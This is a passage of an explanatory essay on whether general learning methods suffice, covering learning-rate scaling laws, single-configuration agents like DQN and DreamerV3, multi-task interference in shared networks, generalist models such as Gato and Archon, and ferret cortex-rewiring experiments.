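Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, looked for a pattern in results instead of deriving one from theory. They trained about 3,700 language models from scratch, using nearly a million hours of processor time. For models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters and 2 to 100 billion training tokens, they searched a grid for the best learning rate and batch size, then fitted straight lines to the logarithms of the results. The outcome, known as Step Law, is

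best learning rate = 1.79 × N^(−0.713) × D^0.307

best batch size in tokens = 0.58 × D^0.571

where N is the number of parameters, leaving out the table that turns tokens into numbers, and D is the number of training tokens. For a model with 10⁹ parameters and 10¹¹ tokens, this gives

learning rate = 1.79 × 10^(−6.417) × 10^3.377 = 1.79 × 10^(−3.04) ≈ 0.0016

batch size = 0.58 × 10^6.281 ≈ 1.1 million tokens

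so training takes about 90,000 steps. With ten times as many parameters and the same data, the learning rate is multiplied by 10^(−0.713), or 0.19, and falls to about 0.0003. The batch size stays the same because N does not appear in its formula.

Li and colleagues left the case of 10⁹ parameters and 10¹¹ tokens out of the fit and trained 120 models at that scale as a test. The predicted settings gave a loss 0.09% above the lowest they found. Earlier formulas gave losses 0.4% to 1% above the lowest, which is also fairly close, since the loss is nearly flat around the best settings. A model with 10¹⁰ parameters is outside the range they studied, so the figure of 0.0003 is an extrapolation.

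The formula also worked when the data changed. Li and colleagues added Chinese text to the training data, and in another test they replaced much of the English with program code, which made up 57% of the data. The predicted settings gave a loss within 0.25% of the lowest. By contrast, Melis and colleagues had found in 2017 that settings tuned on one small collection of English text did badly on another. One likely reason is that small collections require strong regularisation, and regularisation settings transfer worst. Li and colleagues used no dropout and never varied weight decay.

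### Where the formulas disagree

Other teams have fitted their own formulas for the learning rate. Porian and colleagues (2024) proposed 3.7 × N^(−0.36). The Chinese company DeepSeek (2024) used 0.3188 × C^(−0.125), where C is the amount of computation, roughly 6 × N × D. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) found 0.371 × N^(−0.417) × D^0.086 for a European project that builds open language models. The table applies each formula to 10¹¹ training tokens.

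| Formula | Learning rate for 10⁹ parameters | Learning rate for 10¹⁰ parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Step Law | 0.0016 | 0.0003 |
| Porian and colleagues | 0.0021 | 0.0009 |
| DeepSeek | 0.0008 | 0.0006 |
| Ajroldi and colleagues | 0.0006 | 0.0002 |

In each column, the highest value is about four times the lowest. An older OpenAI formula from 2020, 0.003239 − 0.0001395 × ln N, fails for large models because it reaches zero at about 12 billion parameters.

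Part of the disagreement comes from how the learning rate declines during training. All these formulas predict the peak learning rate, but the best peak depends on where the decline ends. Li and colleagues found that the best peak is lower when the rate falls to a tenth of its peak, as was common, than when it always falls to 0.00001.

The formulas also differ on whether more data calls for a higher or a lower learning rate. Ajroldi and colleagues found both patterns in the same experiments. As data increased, the best learning rate rose slightly when they chose the best batch size for each amount of data, but fell when they fixed the batch size. More data favours larger batches, which allow bigger steps, and this can hide the decline. Hardware often determines the batch size, so an engineer who used the formula for jointly chosen settings could raise the learning rate when it should be lowered.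 On a larger model left out of the fit, their predictions for jointly chosen settings missed the best learning rate on the grid by 37% on average and the best batch size by 22%.

Shulgin, von Rütte and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory*, explain the decline mathematically by finding the settings that minimize a proven upper limit on the error after a given number of steps. If momentum and batch size are fixed, the best learning rate is proportional to √(batch size ÷ data), the same rule that Mlodozeniec and colleagues use. But the theory does not fully reconcile the formulas. With ten times as much data, Step Law makes the batch 3.7 times as large and doubles the learning rate. For the same change in batch size, the square-root rule multiplies the learning rate by √(3.7 ÷ 10), or about 0.6. The theory leaves out weight decay and changes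 in the learning rate during training, either of which might explain the difference.

Small choices in the fitting matter as well. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, reanalysed the Step Law experiments. With all the data, the best batch size grew as D^0.584, close to the published exponent, but without the runs on the most tokens for each model size it grew as D^0.468. For a run on 10 trillion tokens, these two fits recommend batches of about 18 million and 8 million tokens. Schaipp proposes modelling the loss itself:

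loss = E + A/N^α + B/M^β + C/K^γ

Here M is the batch size in tokens, K is the number of steps, and the other letters are constants to fit. Since M × K = D, the formula implies a best batch size for any amount of data. Fitting it also uses runs with poor batch sizes, which the original method discards. With only 28% of the runs, the fit gave an exponent of 0.555, close to Step Law's 0.571.

Romanyukov, Novikov and colleagues (2026), in *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?*, tested Step Law on models far below its original size range. They trained models with 0.25 to 2 million parameters on simple synthetic stories. The learning rate Step Law predicted was too high in every case, typically by a factor of four. A formula of the same form still fitted well with new constants, and the best batch size again did not depend on the number of parameters. The researchers changed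 the text, vocabulary and warm-up along with the model size, and used one random seed, so size may not be the only cause of the error.

### A prediction for a real model

The Russian company Yandex described its use of such a formula in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a language model with 80 billion weights, about 3 billion of which are active for any one token. Its engineers trained models with about 5 and 10 billion weights on up to 600 billion tokens, and used them to predict settings for a run on 17.5 trillion tokens.

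The learning rate the engineers predicted depended strongly on the form of the formula and on the text they used to measure the loss. When they used held-out documents from the training data, they got 0.00051. But the loss on those documents was a poor guide to quality, since it ranked models in the same order as their benchmark scores only 42% of the time. The engineers then measured the loss on selected code, web pages and benchmark questions, and these rankings agreed with the scores 87% to 94% of the time. The average prediction rose to 0.00082, give or take 0.00021.

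The Yandex engineers also ran into a problem that the formula could not predict. In an early run at the recommended learning rate, the numbers inside the network grew rapidly and the loss jumped, which had not happened in their smaller models. The engineers reproduced the instability in a model with fewer layers but the full width, tried several remedies, and settled on an extra penalty on large values. In a comparison on 2 trillion tokens, the new settings raised the average benchmark score by only 0.5 points, from 68.6 to 69.1, while better training data had earlier added 3.9. The engineers no longer had to search for a learning rate, but they still had to decide what to measure and fix the training when it failed.

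### DQN on 49 Atari games

Reusing settings on different tasks raises a problem similar to the one with larger models, because tasks, like layers, can produce numbers of very different sizes.

DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN), the Atari agent that Cannell cited, is an early example. Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2015. The network takes in the last four frames of a game as small greyscale pictures and passes them through three convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. For each possible action, it outputs a prediction of future reward, giving less weight to rewards further off. Training moves each prediction towards

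reward + 0.99 × the highest prediction for the next position

Scores differ widely in scale from game to game. A game that awards hundreds of points at a time produces far larger errors than one that awards single points, which makes it hard to find a learning rate that works for both. DQN therefore clips rewards, counting every gain as 1 and every loss as −1, so the agent can't distinguish large gains from small ones. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost at least 200, but both count as 1, and the agent has no reason to prefer the ghost.

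Mnih and colleagues used the same architecture and hyperparameters for all 49 games, but trained separate weights for each. DQN reached more than 75% of a professional games tester's score on 29 games and beat the best earlier learning programs on 43. It made almost no progress in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are rare.

The team chose the settings by an informal search on five of the games and tuned nothing for the other 44. They also decided how far to shrink the pictures, how many frames to combine, and how long the agent should hold each action, but they made these decisions once for all the games. So P2 was already wrong in 2015 about a set of tasks on which deep learning held most of the records, although these tasks all had the same kind of input and a score to maximise.

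### DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks

DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, extended this to more than 150 tasks in eight groups, including Atari games, three-dimensional mazes, simulated robots and *Minecraft*. The inputs are pictures in some tasks and lists of measurements in others, and actions can be button presses or continuous movements. DreamerV3 again trains new weights for each task. It learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next and what reward will follow, and then practises on sequences the model generates.

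Its designers kept one configuration by making the learning insensitive to scale at several points. Large inputs and prediction targets pass through the function

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

which turns 10 into 2.4, 200 into 5.3 and −1,000 into −6.9. It compresses large values much as clipping does, but a ghost still counts for more than a pellet.

To predict rewards and long-run returns, the network assigns probabilities to a fixed list of values rather than outputting one number. If 5 and 10 are adjacent values on the list, a return of 7 becomes a target of 60% on 5 and 40% on 10. The gradients then depend on the probabilities, not on the size of the reward or return.

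To encourage exploration, the agent receives a small bonus for varying its actions. Large rewards would make this bonus negligible, so DreamerV3 also divides returns by the gap between their 5th and 95th percentiles, a range that ignores rare extreme values. It divides only when the gap is greater than 1, because dividing by a smaller gap would magnify noise in tasks with almost no rewards.

The world model has a similar balance problem, since a detailed three-dimensional scene is harder to predict than a simple screen. Training ignores two parts of the model's loss once they fall below a fixed threshold, so the model does not keep refining predictions that are already good enough. When Hafner and colleagues removed these techniques one at a time, each was important for some tasks and made little difference to others, so someone tuning for a single task could have left several of them out.

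With this one configuration, DreamerV3 did better than many specialised methods and was the first program to collect diamonds in *Minecraft* from scratch without human examples. By contrast, in the 2017 work on simulated robots, changing the network size could ruin a standard method's results.

People had still made many choices in advance. The configuration came from the third version of a method developed over several years. It includes convolutional layers for images and fully connected layers for measurements, and the amount of training per step of play differed between groups of tasks. In *Minecraft*, the designers rewarded 12 milestones on the way to a diamond and made blocks break faster, because an agent that is still exploring rarely holds one button long enough to break them at normal speed. The normalisations took skill to invent, but a user with another game can apply them unchanged.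 P2 therefore fails for a wide range of tasks that provide observations, actions and rewards, although someone still has to define the reward.

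## One set of weights for many tasks

DQN and DreamerV3 used one configuration for many tasks but trained new weights for each. In its strongest sense, P3 is about using a single set of weights for many tasks. The LessWrong commenter would be right about P3 in this sense if one network trained on both photographs and speech did much worse than two networks, each trained on one of them.

### Transfer and interference

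Training on one task can improve performance on another. Researchers call this transfer, and they call the opposite effect interference or negative transfer. Both can occur in a network with a single weight w.

Suppose the first task has the loss (w − 1)² and the second has the loss (w + 1)². Two separate networks would settle at w = 1 and w = −1, with no loss at all. A shared network minimises the sum,

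(w − 1)² + (w + 1)² = 2w² + 2

which is lowest at w = 0, where each task has a loss of 1. Training on the tasks one after the other is even worse for the earlier one. The weight goes to 1 and then moves to −1, where the first task's loss is 4. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and engineers usually avoid it by mixing the tasks throughout training.

The conflict disappears if each task has its own weight, or if the network receives a label identifying the task. Let the label t be 1 for the first task and −1 for the second, and let the network multiply w by t. The losses become (w − 1)² and (−w + 1)², which are equal, so w = 1 makes both zero. A network that names objects in photographs and transcribes recordings hardly needs such a label, because the two kinds of input already differ. It needs one when the same photograph could call for either a caption or a map of distances.

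Transfer can occur when tasks have something in common. Suppose the best weight for both tasks is w = 1, but each has only a few noisy examples, so training loss is lowest at w = 1.4 for one and w = 0.6 for the other. Separate networks would each be off by 0.4, while a shared network would settle at w = 1. Real errors rarely cancel exactly, but averaging over more data usually shrinks them.

### Conflicting gradients

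The gradient of a loss is the list of its slopes with respect to every weight. If two tasks have gradients g₁ and g₂, the dot product g₁ · g₂ is the sum of the products of matching entries. A small step −ηg₂, which lowers the second loss, changes the first loss by about

−η(g₁ · g₂)

If the dot product is negative, the first loss rises, and researchers say the gradients conflict. In the one-weight example, the slopes at w = 0 are −2 and 2, so their product is −4.

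Joint training takes the step −η(g₁ + g₂), which changes the first loss by about −η(g₁ · g₁ + g₁ · g₂). So the first loss still falls unless g₁ · g₂ is negative enough to outweigh g₁ · g₁.

Gradients can also conflict when the tasks are fully compatible. For example, the losses (x + 2y)² and (x − 2y)² have gradients (2, 4) and (2, −4) at x = 1 and y = 0, with a dot product of −12. But both losses are zero at x = y = 0, and gradient descent on their sum reaches that point. Counting conflicts during training is therefore a poor way to predict how much accuracy the tasks will lose by sharing weights.

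### Ways to reduce interference

The simplest remedy is to multiply each loss by a constant before adding them. Some reweighting is usually necessary just because tasks use different units. A squared error in distance, for example, is 10,000 times larger in centimetres than in metres. In the one-weight example, if the first loss has a share a of the total and the second has 1 − a, training settles at w = 2a − 1, with these results:

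| Share of the first task | Final w | First loss | Second loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Reweighting decides which task suffers, but as long as the tasks share one weight and have no label, it cannot spare both.

Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed gradient projection. When two gradients conflict, the program removes from each the part that points against the other:

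new g₁ = g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ ÷ g₂ · g₂) × g₂

Suppose g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1). Their sum is (0, 1), and a step along it leaves the first loss unchanged. Projection turns g₁ into (½, ½) and g₂ into (0, 1). The new sum is (½, 1½), which lowers both losses. But projection can't create a solution where none exists. In the one-weight example, it removes both gradients entirely once w is between −1 and 1, so training stops.

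Engineers can also give each task some weights of its own, typically an output layer on top of a shared network. In a mixture of experts, the network learns how to divide its weights. Some layers contain several small networks, called experts, and a trained router sends each token to one or a few of them. A layer with eight experts that uses one per token has about eight times as many weights as a layer with a single expert, but needs little more computation. Tokens from photographs and text can then use different experts without anyone assigning them in advance.

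A larger network helps too, because it has more room to store what each task needs without overwriting the others. Two random directions in n dimensions are close to perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/√n, or 0.001 for a million weights, although gradients from real tasks aren't random directions.

### Whether the plain sum is enough

By 2022 researchers had published many methods for manipulating the gradients of different tasks. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin et al., 2022) compared several of them with the plain sum of the losses, on image tasks and simulated robot arms. With the regularisation and stabilising techniques normally used for single tasks, the plain sum matched or beat the special methods. Kurin and colleagues suggest that those methods had worked largely by acting as regularisers. The special methods are also slower,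 because most need a separate gradient for every task. With 40 tasks, that can mean 40 backward passes instead of one.

In the same year Derrick Xin and colleagues at Google, in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tried many fixed weightings of the losses on language and vision tasks. A well-chosen fixed weighting could match any trade-off between tasks that the special methods reached. Some reported gains had come from comparisons with poorly tuned baselines, much as with the LSTM and AdamW.

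In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, however, Hu and colleagues (2023) proved that for linear networks too small to fit every task, minimizing a weighted sum of the task losses can miss some of the best trade-offs, especially the balanced ones. This limit applies when the network lacks capacity, and the usual response in practice is to use a larger one.

Sharing weights adds hyperparameters, since a person or program must choose how much each task counts, and this supports P2 a little. But Kurin and Xin's results suggest that ordinary tuning is enough to make these choices, so handling interference does not require a new kind of expertise.

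### Two ways to match sizes

How good a shared network looks depends partly on the size of the networks it is compared with. Suppose three specialist networks have 100 million weights each. An engineer could save all three in one file with a switch that picks the right one for each input. The combined system would have 300 million weights and perform exactly as well as the specialists, but it wouldn't be considered a general network.

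The trick shows that a flexible enough network of 300 million weights can in principle match the three specialists, since it could behave like all three side by side. If it does worse, training has failed to find a solution that exists. Matching them is harder for a shared network of 100 million weights, which must handle three tasks with as many weights as one specialist uses for a single task. Omni-C, the shared encoder for photographs, sound and text, had this limit, and after fine-tuning it scored two to three points below the separate encoders.

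### MultiModel and the five vision tasks

*One Model To Learn Them All* (Kaiser and colleagues, 2017) introduced Google's MultiModel, an early attempt to train one network on very different tasks. Four of its eight tasks were classifying photographs, captioning pictures, transcribing speech and parsing English sentences. The other four were translating from English into two other languages and from each of them into English. The network had small input and output networks for each modality, and its shared part combined convolution, attention and a mixture of experts.

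Kaiser and colleagues also trained the same architecture on single tasks for a similar number of steps. The table gives accuracy, which for the last three tasks means the share of output tokens the network got right.

| Task | Trained on all eight | Trained alone |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 66% | 67% |
| English to German | 72% | 71% |
| Speech | 41% | 23% |
| Parsing | 98% | 97% |

Sharing weights across tasks lowered the score on ImageNet photographs by one point and improved the other three, with the largest gain in speech. Parsing had little training data, and it improved even when ImageNet was the only other task. The share of sentences parsed without any mistake rose from 11.7% when parsing was trained alone to 12.7% with ImageNet and 14.5% with all eight tasks. Because photographs contain no grammar, Kaiser and colleagues suggested that the tasks share some useful computation.

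The joint network was still far behind the best specialists of the time. The right category was among its top five guesses for 86% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 95% for the best image networks, and its English–German translations scored 21.2 on the standard measure, compared with 26.0. But the same architecture trained on ImageNet alone was hardly any better, so most of the gap came from the design and its tuning, not from sharing weights. Without that comparison, the figures would seem to support P3.

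Similar tasks do not always help each other more than different ones. *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?* (Standley et al., 2020) reports experiments on five tasks that use the same photograph of a room as input: labelling objects, estimating distance, estimating which way each surface faces, finding edges, and finding distinctive points. One network for all five often did worse overall than separate networks. Learning surface directions tended to help the other tasks, but accuracy on surface directions tended to fall when the network also learned another task.

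The pattern also changed with network size and the amount of data, so nobody could draw up a fixed list of compatible tasks. Five tasks can form 2⁵ − 1 = 31 groups. Standley and colleagues used a search program to divide the tasks among a few networks within a limited amount of computation. The best division did better than both a single network for all five tasks and five small specialists. Their results support P3 for moderately sized networks, but the best number of networks was often between one and five.

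### Gato and its Atari specialist

DeepMind's Gato, from *A Generalist Agent* (Reed and colleagues, 2022), widened the range to 604 tasks. This transformer, with 1.2 billion weights, played Atari games, captioned images, held simple conversations and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. It turned all its inputs and outputs into tokens, including button presses and joint movements, and learned to predict the next action in recordings of other agents. It reached at least half the expert's score on more than 450 of the tasks.

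Gato did better than the average human player on 23 of 51 Atari games. A network of the same size that Reed and colleagues trained only on Atari did so on 44. Interference between tasks may explain some of this gap. But Atari made up only a small share of Gato's training, so Gato also trained less on these games, and the comparison cannot separate the two causes.

The Atari specialist is a counterexample to a strong form of P3 because, unlike DQN, it played all its games with one set of weights. However, most of the recordings came from agents that DeepMind had trained on separate tasks, so Gato needed hundreds of other networks to learn, even though it replaced them at run time.

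### Competition between modalities at larger scale

Aghajanyan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, measured how interference changes with size. They ran over 250 experiments with seven kinds of data, including text, speech, images, code and molecules, on networks with 8 million to 30 billion weights. For a network trained on two kinds of data, they fitted

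joint loss = average of the separate losses − C + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants for each pair. C is the most that the two kinds of data can help each other. The last two terms measure competition, and both shrink as the network and its data grow.

As an invented example, let C be 0.1 and α be 0.25, and ignore the data term. If competition adds 0.2 to the loss at 1 billion weights, sharing raises the loss by 0.1 overall. At 16 billion weights, competition adds half as much, because 16^0.25 = 2, so sharing leaves the loss unchanged. In any larger network, sharing lowers the loss.

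For speech and text, the fitted formula put the break-even point at about 28 billion weights and 45 billion tokens. Aghajanyan and colleagues then trained a network with 30 billion weights on both, and it clearly outperformed the corresponding networks for speech alone and text alone. The test is strong because they made the prediction from smaller networks. But it covers only one pair, and other pairs have their own constants. The result also helps explain why Omni-C and Gato lost accuracy by sharing, since both were far below 28 billion weights.

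In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor and colleagues (2025) trained 457 networks on images and text together from the start. They tested whether a shared network benefits from a separate image encoder and found no inherent advantage. Networks that took image patches straight into the shared layers did better at small sizes and were more efficient to train. The study did not compare shared networks with single-modality specialists.

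They also found that a mixture of experts improved results substantially. Many experts came to specialise in images or text without being assigned to either, and this learned division worked better than one fixed by modality. So a network that can learn how to divide its weights shares some and separates others. In P3, one network and several networks are alternatives, but a mixture of experts is partly both.

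### Crab+ and fine-tuning on seven audio-visual tasks

Interference was still a problem in 2026. In *Crab+*, Cai, Du and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two existing models that take in video with sound, one built on the language model LLaMA2 and the other Qwen2.5-Omni. They used 17 datasets covering seven kinds of task, such as recognising emotions, finding when an event happens, marking the object that makes a sound, and answering questions. When they simply mixed all the data, performance on about 55% of tasks was worse than with separate training.

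Cai and colleagues blame differences between the tasks. Marking the pixels of a violin requires precise positions, while identifying which instrument plays at the same time as the flute requires timing and some reasoning. They first tried to fix this by changing the training data. They used another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to expand each bare answer, such as "violin", into an explanation of what can be heard and seen, so that tasks with very different answers shared intermediate steps.

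Their other remedy was a form of mixture of experts. They fine-tuned both models with LoRA, which freezes a network's existing weights and trains small extra tables of weights. They used several sets of these tables instead of one set for all tasks, with a router that chooses among them for each token. With both changes, performance was better than with separate training on nearly 88% of tasks.

The original 55% may overstate the problem for networks trained in full, because LoRA trains only a small number of weights, and interference should be worst when tasks compete for so few. But many companies adapt models with LoRA, and for them the usual shortcut of pooling all the data can make most tasks worse. The remedies took work to devise, but other engineers can reuse the router on different tasks.

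### Archon and experts of equal total size

*Archon* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared one model, also called Archon, with a group of experts that together had as many weights. Archon produces talking digital people. Its central network, a language model with about 1 billion weights, works with text, speech, facial movement, images and simplified video, and learned 72 tasks from 6,000 hours of people talking to a camera. Each expert produced only one modality, but had the same architecture, data and training settings as Archon.

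The table gives results for making a video from a photograph and a speech recording. The two distances measure how much the generated frames and videos differ statistically from real ones. Lower distances and higher lip-sync confidence are better.

| System | Frame distance | Video distance | Lip-sync confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate experts | 7.28 | 170 | 3.21 |
| Archon, straight to video | 13.76 | 128 | 3.09 |
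| Archon, with intermediate steps | 6.82 | 94 | 5.21 |

In the last row, Archon produces the shape of the face, its expressions and a written description before it produces the video. With these steps it beat the experts on every measure, both on this collection of videos and on another. Without them it did worse than the experts on two of the three measures shown here. The result is good evidence that one network can outperform a set of experts, but weaker evidence that shared weights alone are the reason. Much of the advantage depends on the intermediate steps, which a network for one modality can't perform.

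Bao and colleagues had to prevent some tasks from crowding out others. Five seconds of ordinary video would take about 9,000 tokens, compared with 940 for the sound, so video would have dominated the training. They replaced it with a map of 21 facial regions, such as eyelids and nose, which needs about a quarter as many tokens. They also chose how often to train on each task by the formula

weight = log(perplexity) ÷ number of tasks with the same kind of output

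so that hard tasks and rare outputs got more attention. A task with a log-perplexity of 4 among 20 tasks that produce speech gets a weight of 0.2, while one with a log-perplexity of 2 among 5 tasks that produce images gets 0.4. This replaces 72 settings with one rule.

Bao and colleagues also compared Archon with specialist models from other teams. Archon produced more realistic video than three systems for animating faces, although the best of them, Hallo3, had slightly higher lip-sync confidence. FaceTTS, which generates a voice to suit a photograph, produced speech with less distortion (7.94 against Archon's 8.92 on one dataset), but Archon's voices matched the speakers' identities slightly better. Bao and colleagues attribute Archon's higher distortion to its light, general-purpose converter from tokens to sound, whereas FaceTTS has a heavier one built for the task. If they are right,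 the difference in distortion comes from the output stage rather than from interference between tasks in Archon's shared weights.

### Rho-1

*Rho-1* (2026), an October announcement from the AI company Reka, describes a network with 19 billion weights that handles text, images, video and robot actions. In one demonstration, a user asked it to draw a lighthouse, put a box around it, turn the picture into a video, change the weather to a snowstorm, and explain how the two videos differed. The same network did all five tasks without using other models.

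Its layers form two parallel stacks. One processes text and finished pictures, and the other turns random noise into a new picture or video in eight passes. The stacks share attention, so each can use what the other has processed. The network therefore has parts dedicated to particular jobs, even though its makers present it as a replacement for a collection of specialized models.

Reka argues that when a central model delegates to specialists, every handover takes time and each specialist receives only a narrow request without the full context. That is a reason to prefer one network even if each of its skills is slightly weaker. But Reka calls Rho-1 a research preview and doesn't list sound among its modalities. In the demonstration, while working out its last answer, the model also mistakenly described the first video as sunny "with falling snow", though the snow belonged only in the second.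 The demonstration shows that one set of weights can do many kinds of work, but a single conversation can't show how well it does them compared with specialists.

### Google's general and specialised models

Google's products seem to offer evidence for both sides. Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni* presented a model meant to create anything from any input, starting with video. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026), the technical summary of the first version, describes a transformer that takes text, images, sound and video and produces video with sound. Google promised to add images and sound as separate outputs later.

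A later version, Omni 1.1 Flash, replaced the specialised video model Veo 3.1 in the Gemini app, according to Google. In November 2026, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026) announced clips of up to 15 seconds and a 30% lower price. Yet Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists Omni 1.2 Flash alongside separate models for music, speech, images and robots, several of them updated since July. The menu of Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni* page groups Veo, the music model Lyria, the interactive-world model Genie and Gemini Robotics under the heading "Specialized models". For robotics, Google DeepMind pairs a model that issues motor commands with another that plans and reasons.

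This shows that one of the leading AI companies still finds it worthwhile to maintain several sets of weights, but not that a single set would do worse. A company might keep a separate model because it is cheaper to run, because it must fit on a robot's own computer, because customers have built products around it, or because a different team developed it. Isolating interference between tasks would require a test of models matched for size, data and training, which a product list does not provide.

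Missing features are equally hard to interpret. Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview* lists video and text as outputs and marks audio as unsupported. But according to the summary of the first version, Omni Flash could already change people's speech in a video, and Google had restricted this while it studied how to offer it safely. A missing feature may therefore reflect a safety decision rather than a limit of the shared weights.

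Omni's replacement of Veo 3.1 does not refute P3 either. Omni accepts many kinds of input, but Google DeepMind lists it in its directory as a "video generation and editing model", and its makers acknowledge that it has trouble with complex motion, accurate lettering and consistency across edits. It may be better described as a specialized video model with broad knowledge than as one model for everything.

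### When specialists still win

Specialist models have the clearest advantage when the shared network is small for the number of tasks it must learn, as with Omni-C and the five vision tasks. They also tend to do better when a task gets only a small share of the joint training, which may explain Gato's weaker Atari results. The same is true when a task benefits from a computationally demanding component that the general system lacks, such as FaceTTS's sound generator. Tasks with little data of their own are more likely to gain from sharing, as parsing and speech did in MultiModel.

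P3 is therefore true of some networks and false of others. Where sharing lowers accuracy, the loss in controlled comparisons is often a few points, and for speech and text it became a gain at 30 billion weights. These results mostly don't fit the commenter's claim that one network would not work very well on both images and audio. The main exception is careless joint fine-tuning, which worsened performance on most of Cai and colleagues' tasks until they changed the data and added a router.

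Running costs may be a better reason to keep specialists. A transformer performs roughly two arithmetic operations per active weight for every token, so a general model with 20 billion active weights needs about 20 times as much computation per token as a specialist with 1 billion. A call centre that only transcribes telephone conversations has little use for the larger model's extra capacity. Specialists become expensive as the number of tasks grows, because each needs its own training data, training runs and upkeep. A request that involves several tasks also has to pass from one specialist to the next.

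## What the brain suggests about one learning method

One brain can recognise faces, follow speech and learn to drive, so both sides of the 2015 exchange appealed to it. Cannell took the brain as proof that general learning machinery is enough. His critics pointed out that it has specialised regions in much the same places in everyone. If every region learns by the same method with the same settings, the brain is a general intelligence that needs neither the task-specific architectures of P1 nor the repeated tuning of P2. But if every region runs its own algorithm, the brain looks more like Watson, the collection of separate programs that the LessWrong commenter preferred to a single network.

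### Mountcastle's hypothesis

The neocortex is the outer sheet of a mammal's brain. It has about six layers of neurons nearly everywhere, although its regions do very different work. The primary visual cortex receives signals from the eyes, and the primary auditory cortex receives signals from the ears. In *An Organizing Principle for Cerebral Function* (1978), the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that all these regions perform the same basic operation on whatever signals they receive. On this view, a region is visual or auditory because of its connections, not because its tissue is special.

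In his talk *Computational diversity and the mesoscale organization of the neocortex* (2014), the psychologist Gary Marcus argued against this idea, but began with reasons to take it seriously. He acknowledged that regions of the neocortex look surprisingly similar, both to each other and across species. He also cited a 2012 study of the touch-sensing cortex of rodents, in which knowing the cell types was enough to predict about 75% of the variation in how the cells connect. That suggests a standard wiring plan, though a study of one region can't show that other regions follow it.

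In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, Cannell also argued from the size of the genome. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections between neurons. The genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, so it would have to be more than 16,000 times as long to store even one bit per connection. Genes must therefore specify rules for growing large areas of tissue, and much of the remaining detail must be learned.

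This limit doesn't settle how uniform the cortex is, because the hypothesis has at least three versions and the genome can hold enough information for any of them.

| Version | What differs between regions | Closest equivalent in engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Identical circuits | Connections to the rest of the brain, and what the region has learned | Same architecture and hyperparameters, different weights |
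| Regional settings | Also quantities such as the density of each type of neuron | Same learning method, hyperparameters tuned for each region |
| Many algorithms | The computation itself | Different methods for different tasks |

Regional settings would take up very little of the genome. If the brain had 200 regions with 50 settings each, and each setting took 10 bits, the total would be 100,000 bits, or less than 0.002% of the genome.

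### Ferrets with visual input to the auditory cortex

Signals from the eyes and ears normally reach the cortex through separate parts of the thalamus, which acts as a relay. In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) operated on ferrets one day after birth. They cut off the auditory thalamus from its usual input and removed a midbrain structure where many fibres from the eyes normally end. Some of these fibres then grew into the auditory thalamus, which passed their signals to the auditory cortex along its normal route. The surgery changed the activity that reached the cortex without rewiring the cortex itself, and it took place before fibres from the thalamus had entered the cortex.

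When the ferrets were adults, Sharma and colleagues showed them striped patterns at various angles. In a normal visual cortex, each neuron responds most strongly to edges at a particular angle, and neurons that prefer similar angles form patches. The patches for different angles meet at points called pinwheels. The researchers located the patches with a camera that detects small changes in the light reflected by active tissue, and recorded from single neurons with electrodes. In some animals, they also injected a tracer at one spot to find the neurons connected to it.

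| Measurement | Normal visual cortex | Rewired auditory cortex | Normal auditory cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response to stripes (spikes per second) | 14.2 | 13.7 | No visual response found |
| Pinwheels per square millimetre | 4.5 | 1.1 | – |
| Patches of neurons connected to one spot | 12 | 12 | 4 |

Neurons in the rewired cortex were as selective for particular angles as those in a normal visual cortex. But the patches of neurons that responded to the same angle were larger and less regularly spaced. Mriganka Sur, who led the laboratory, told MIT News that the rewired cortex had "less graceful organization".

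The cochlea, in the inner ear, sorts sounds along a line from low to high frequency, and the auditory cortex normally contains a map of that line. *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex* (1990), an earlier paper on rewired ferrets, reported that their auditory cortex instead contained a map of the two-dimensional field of view.

Sur's laboratory also tested whether the animals could use this input to see. It trained ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds, then showed them lights in a part of the visual field that only the rewired pathway could detect. The ferrets gave the response they had learned for light rather than sound. They could also tell wide stripes from narrow ones, but couldn't see stripes as fine as a normal ferret can.

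The poorer vision may be due to the input the auditory cortex received. As Sharma and colleagues point out, most of it came from a different class of retinal cell than the normal visual cortex's input does. The sample was also small, with four rewired animals and three normal ones in the main imaging comparison. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that the auditory cortex does not have a fixed circuit that can process only sound. It can't show whether cortical regions have identical circuits or their own settings, because either settings tuned for hearing or poorer visual input could produce a less orderly map.

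### Objections to the rewiring evidence

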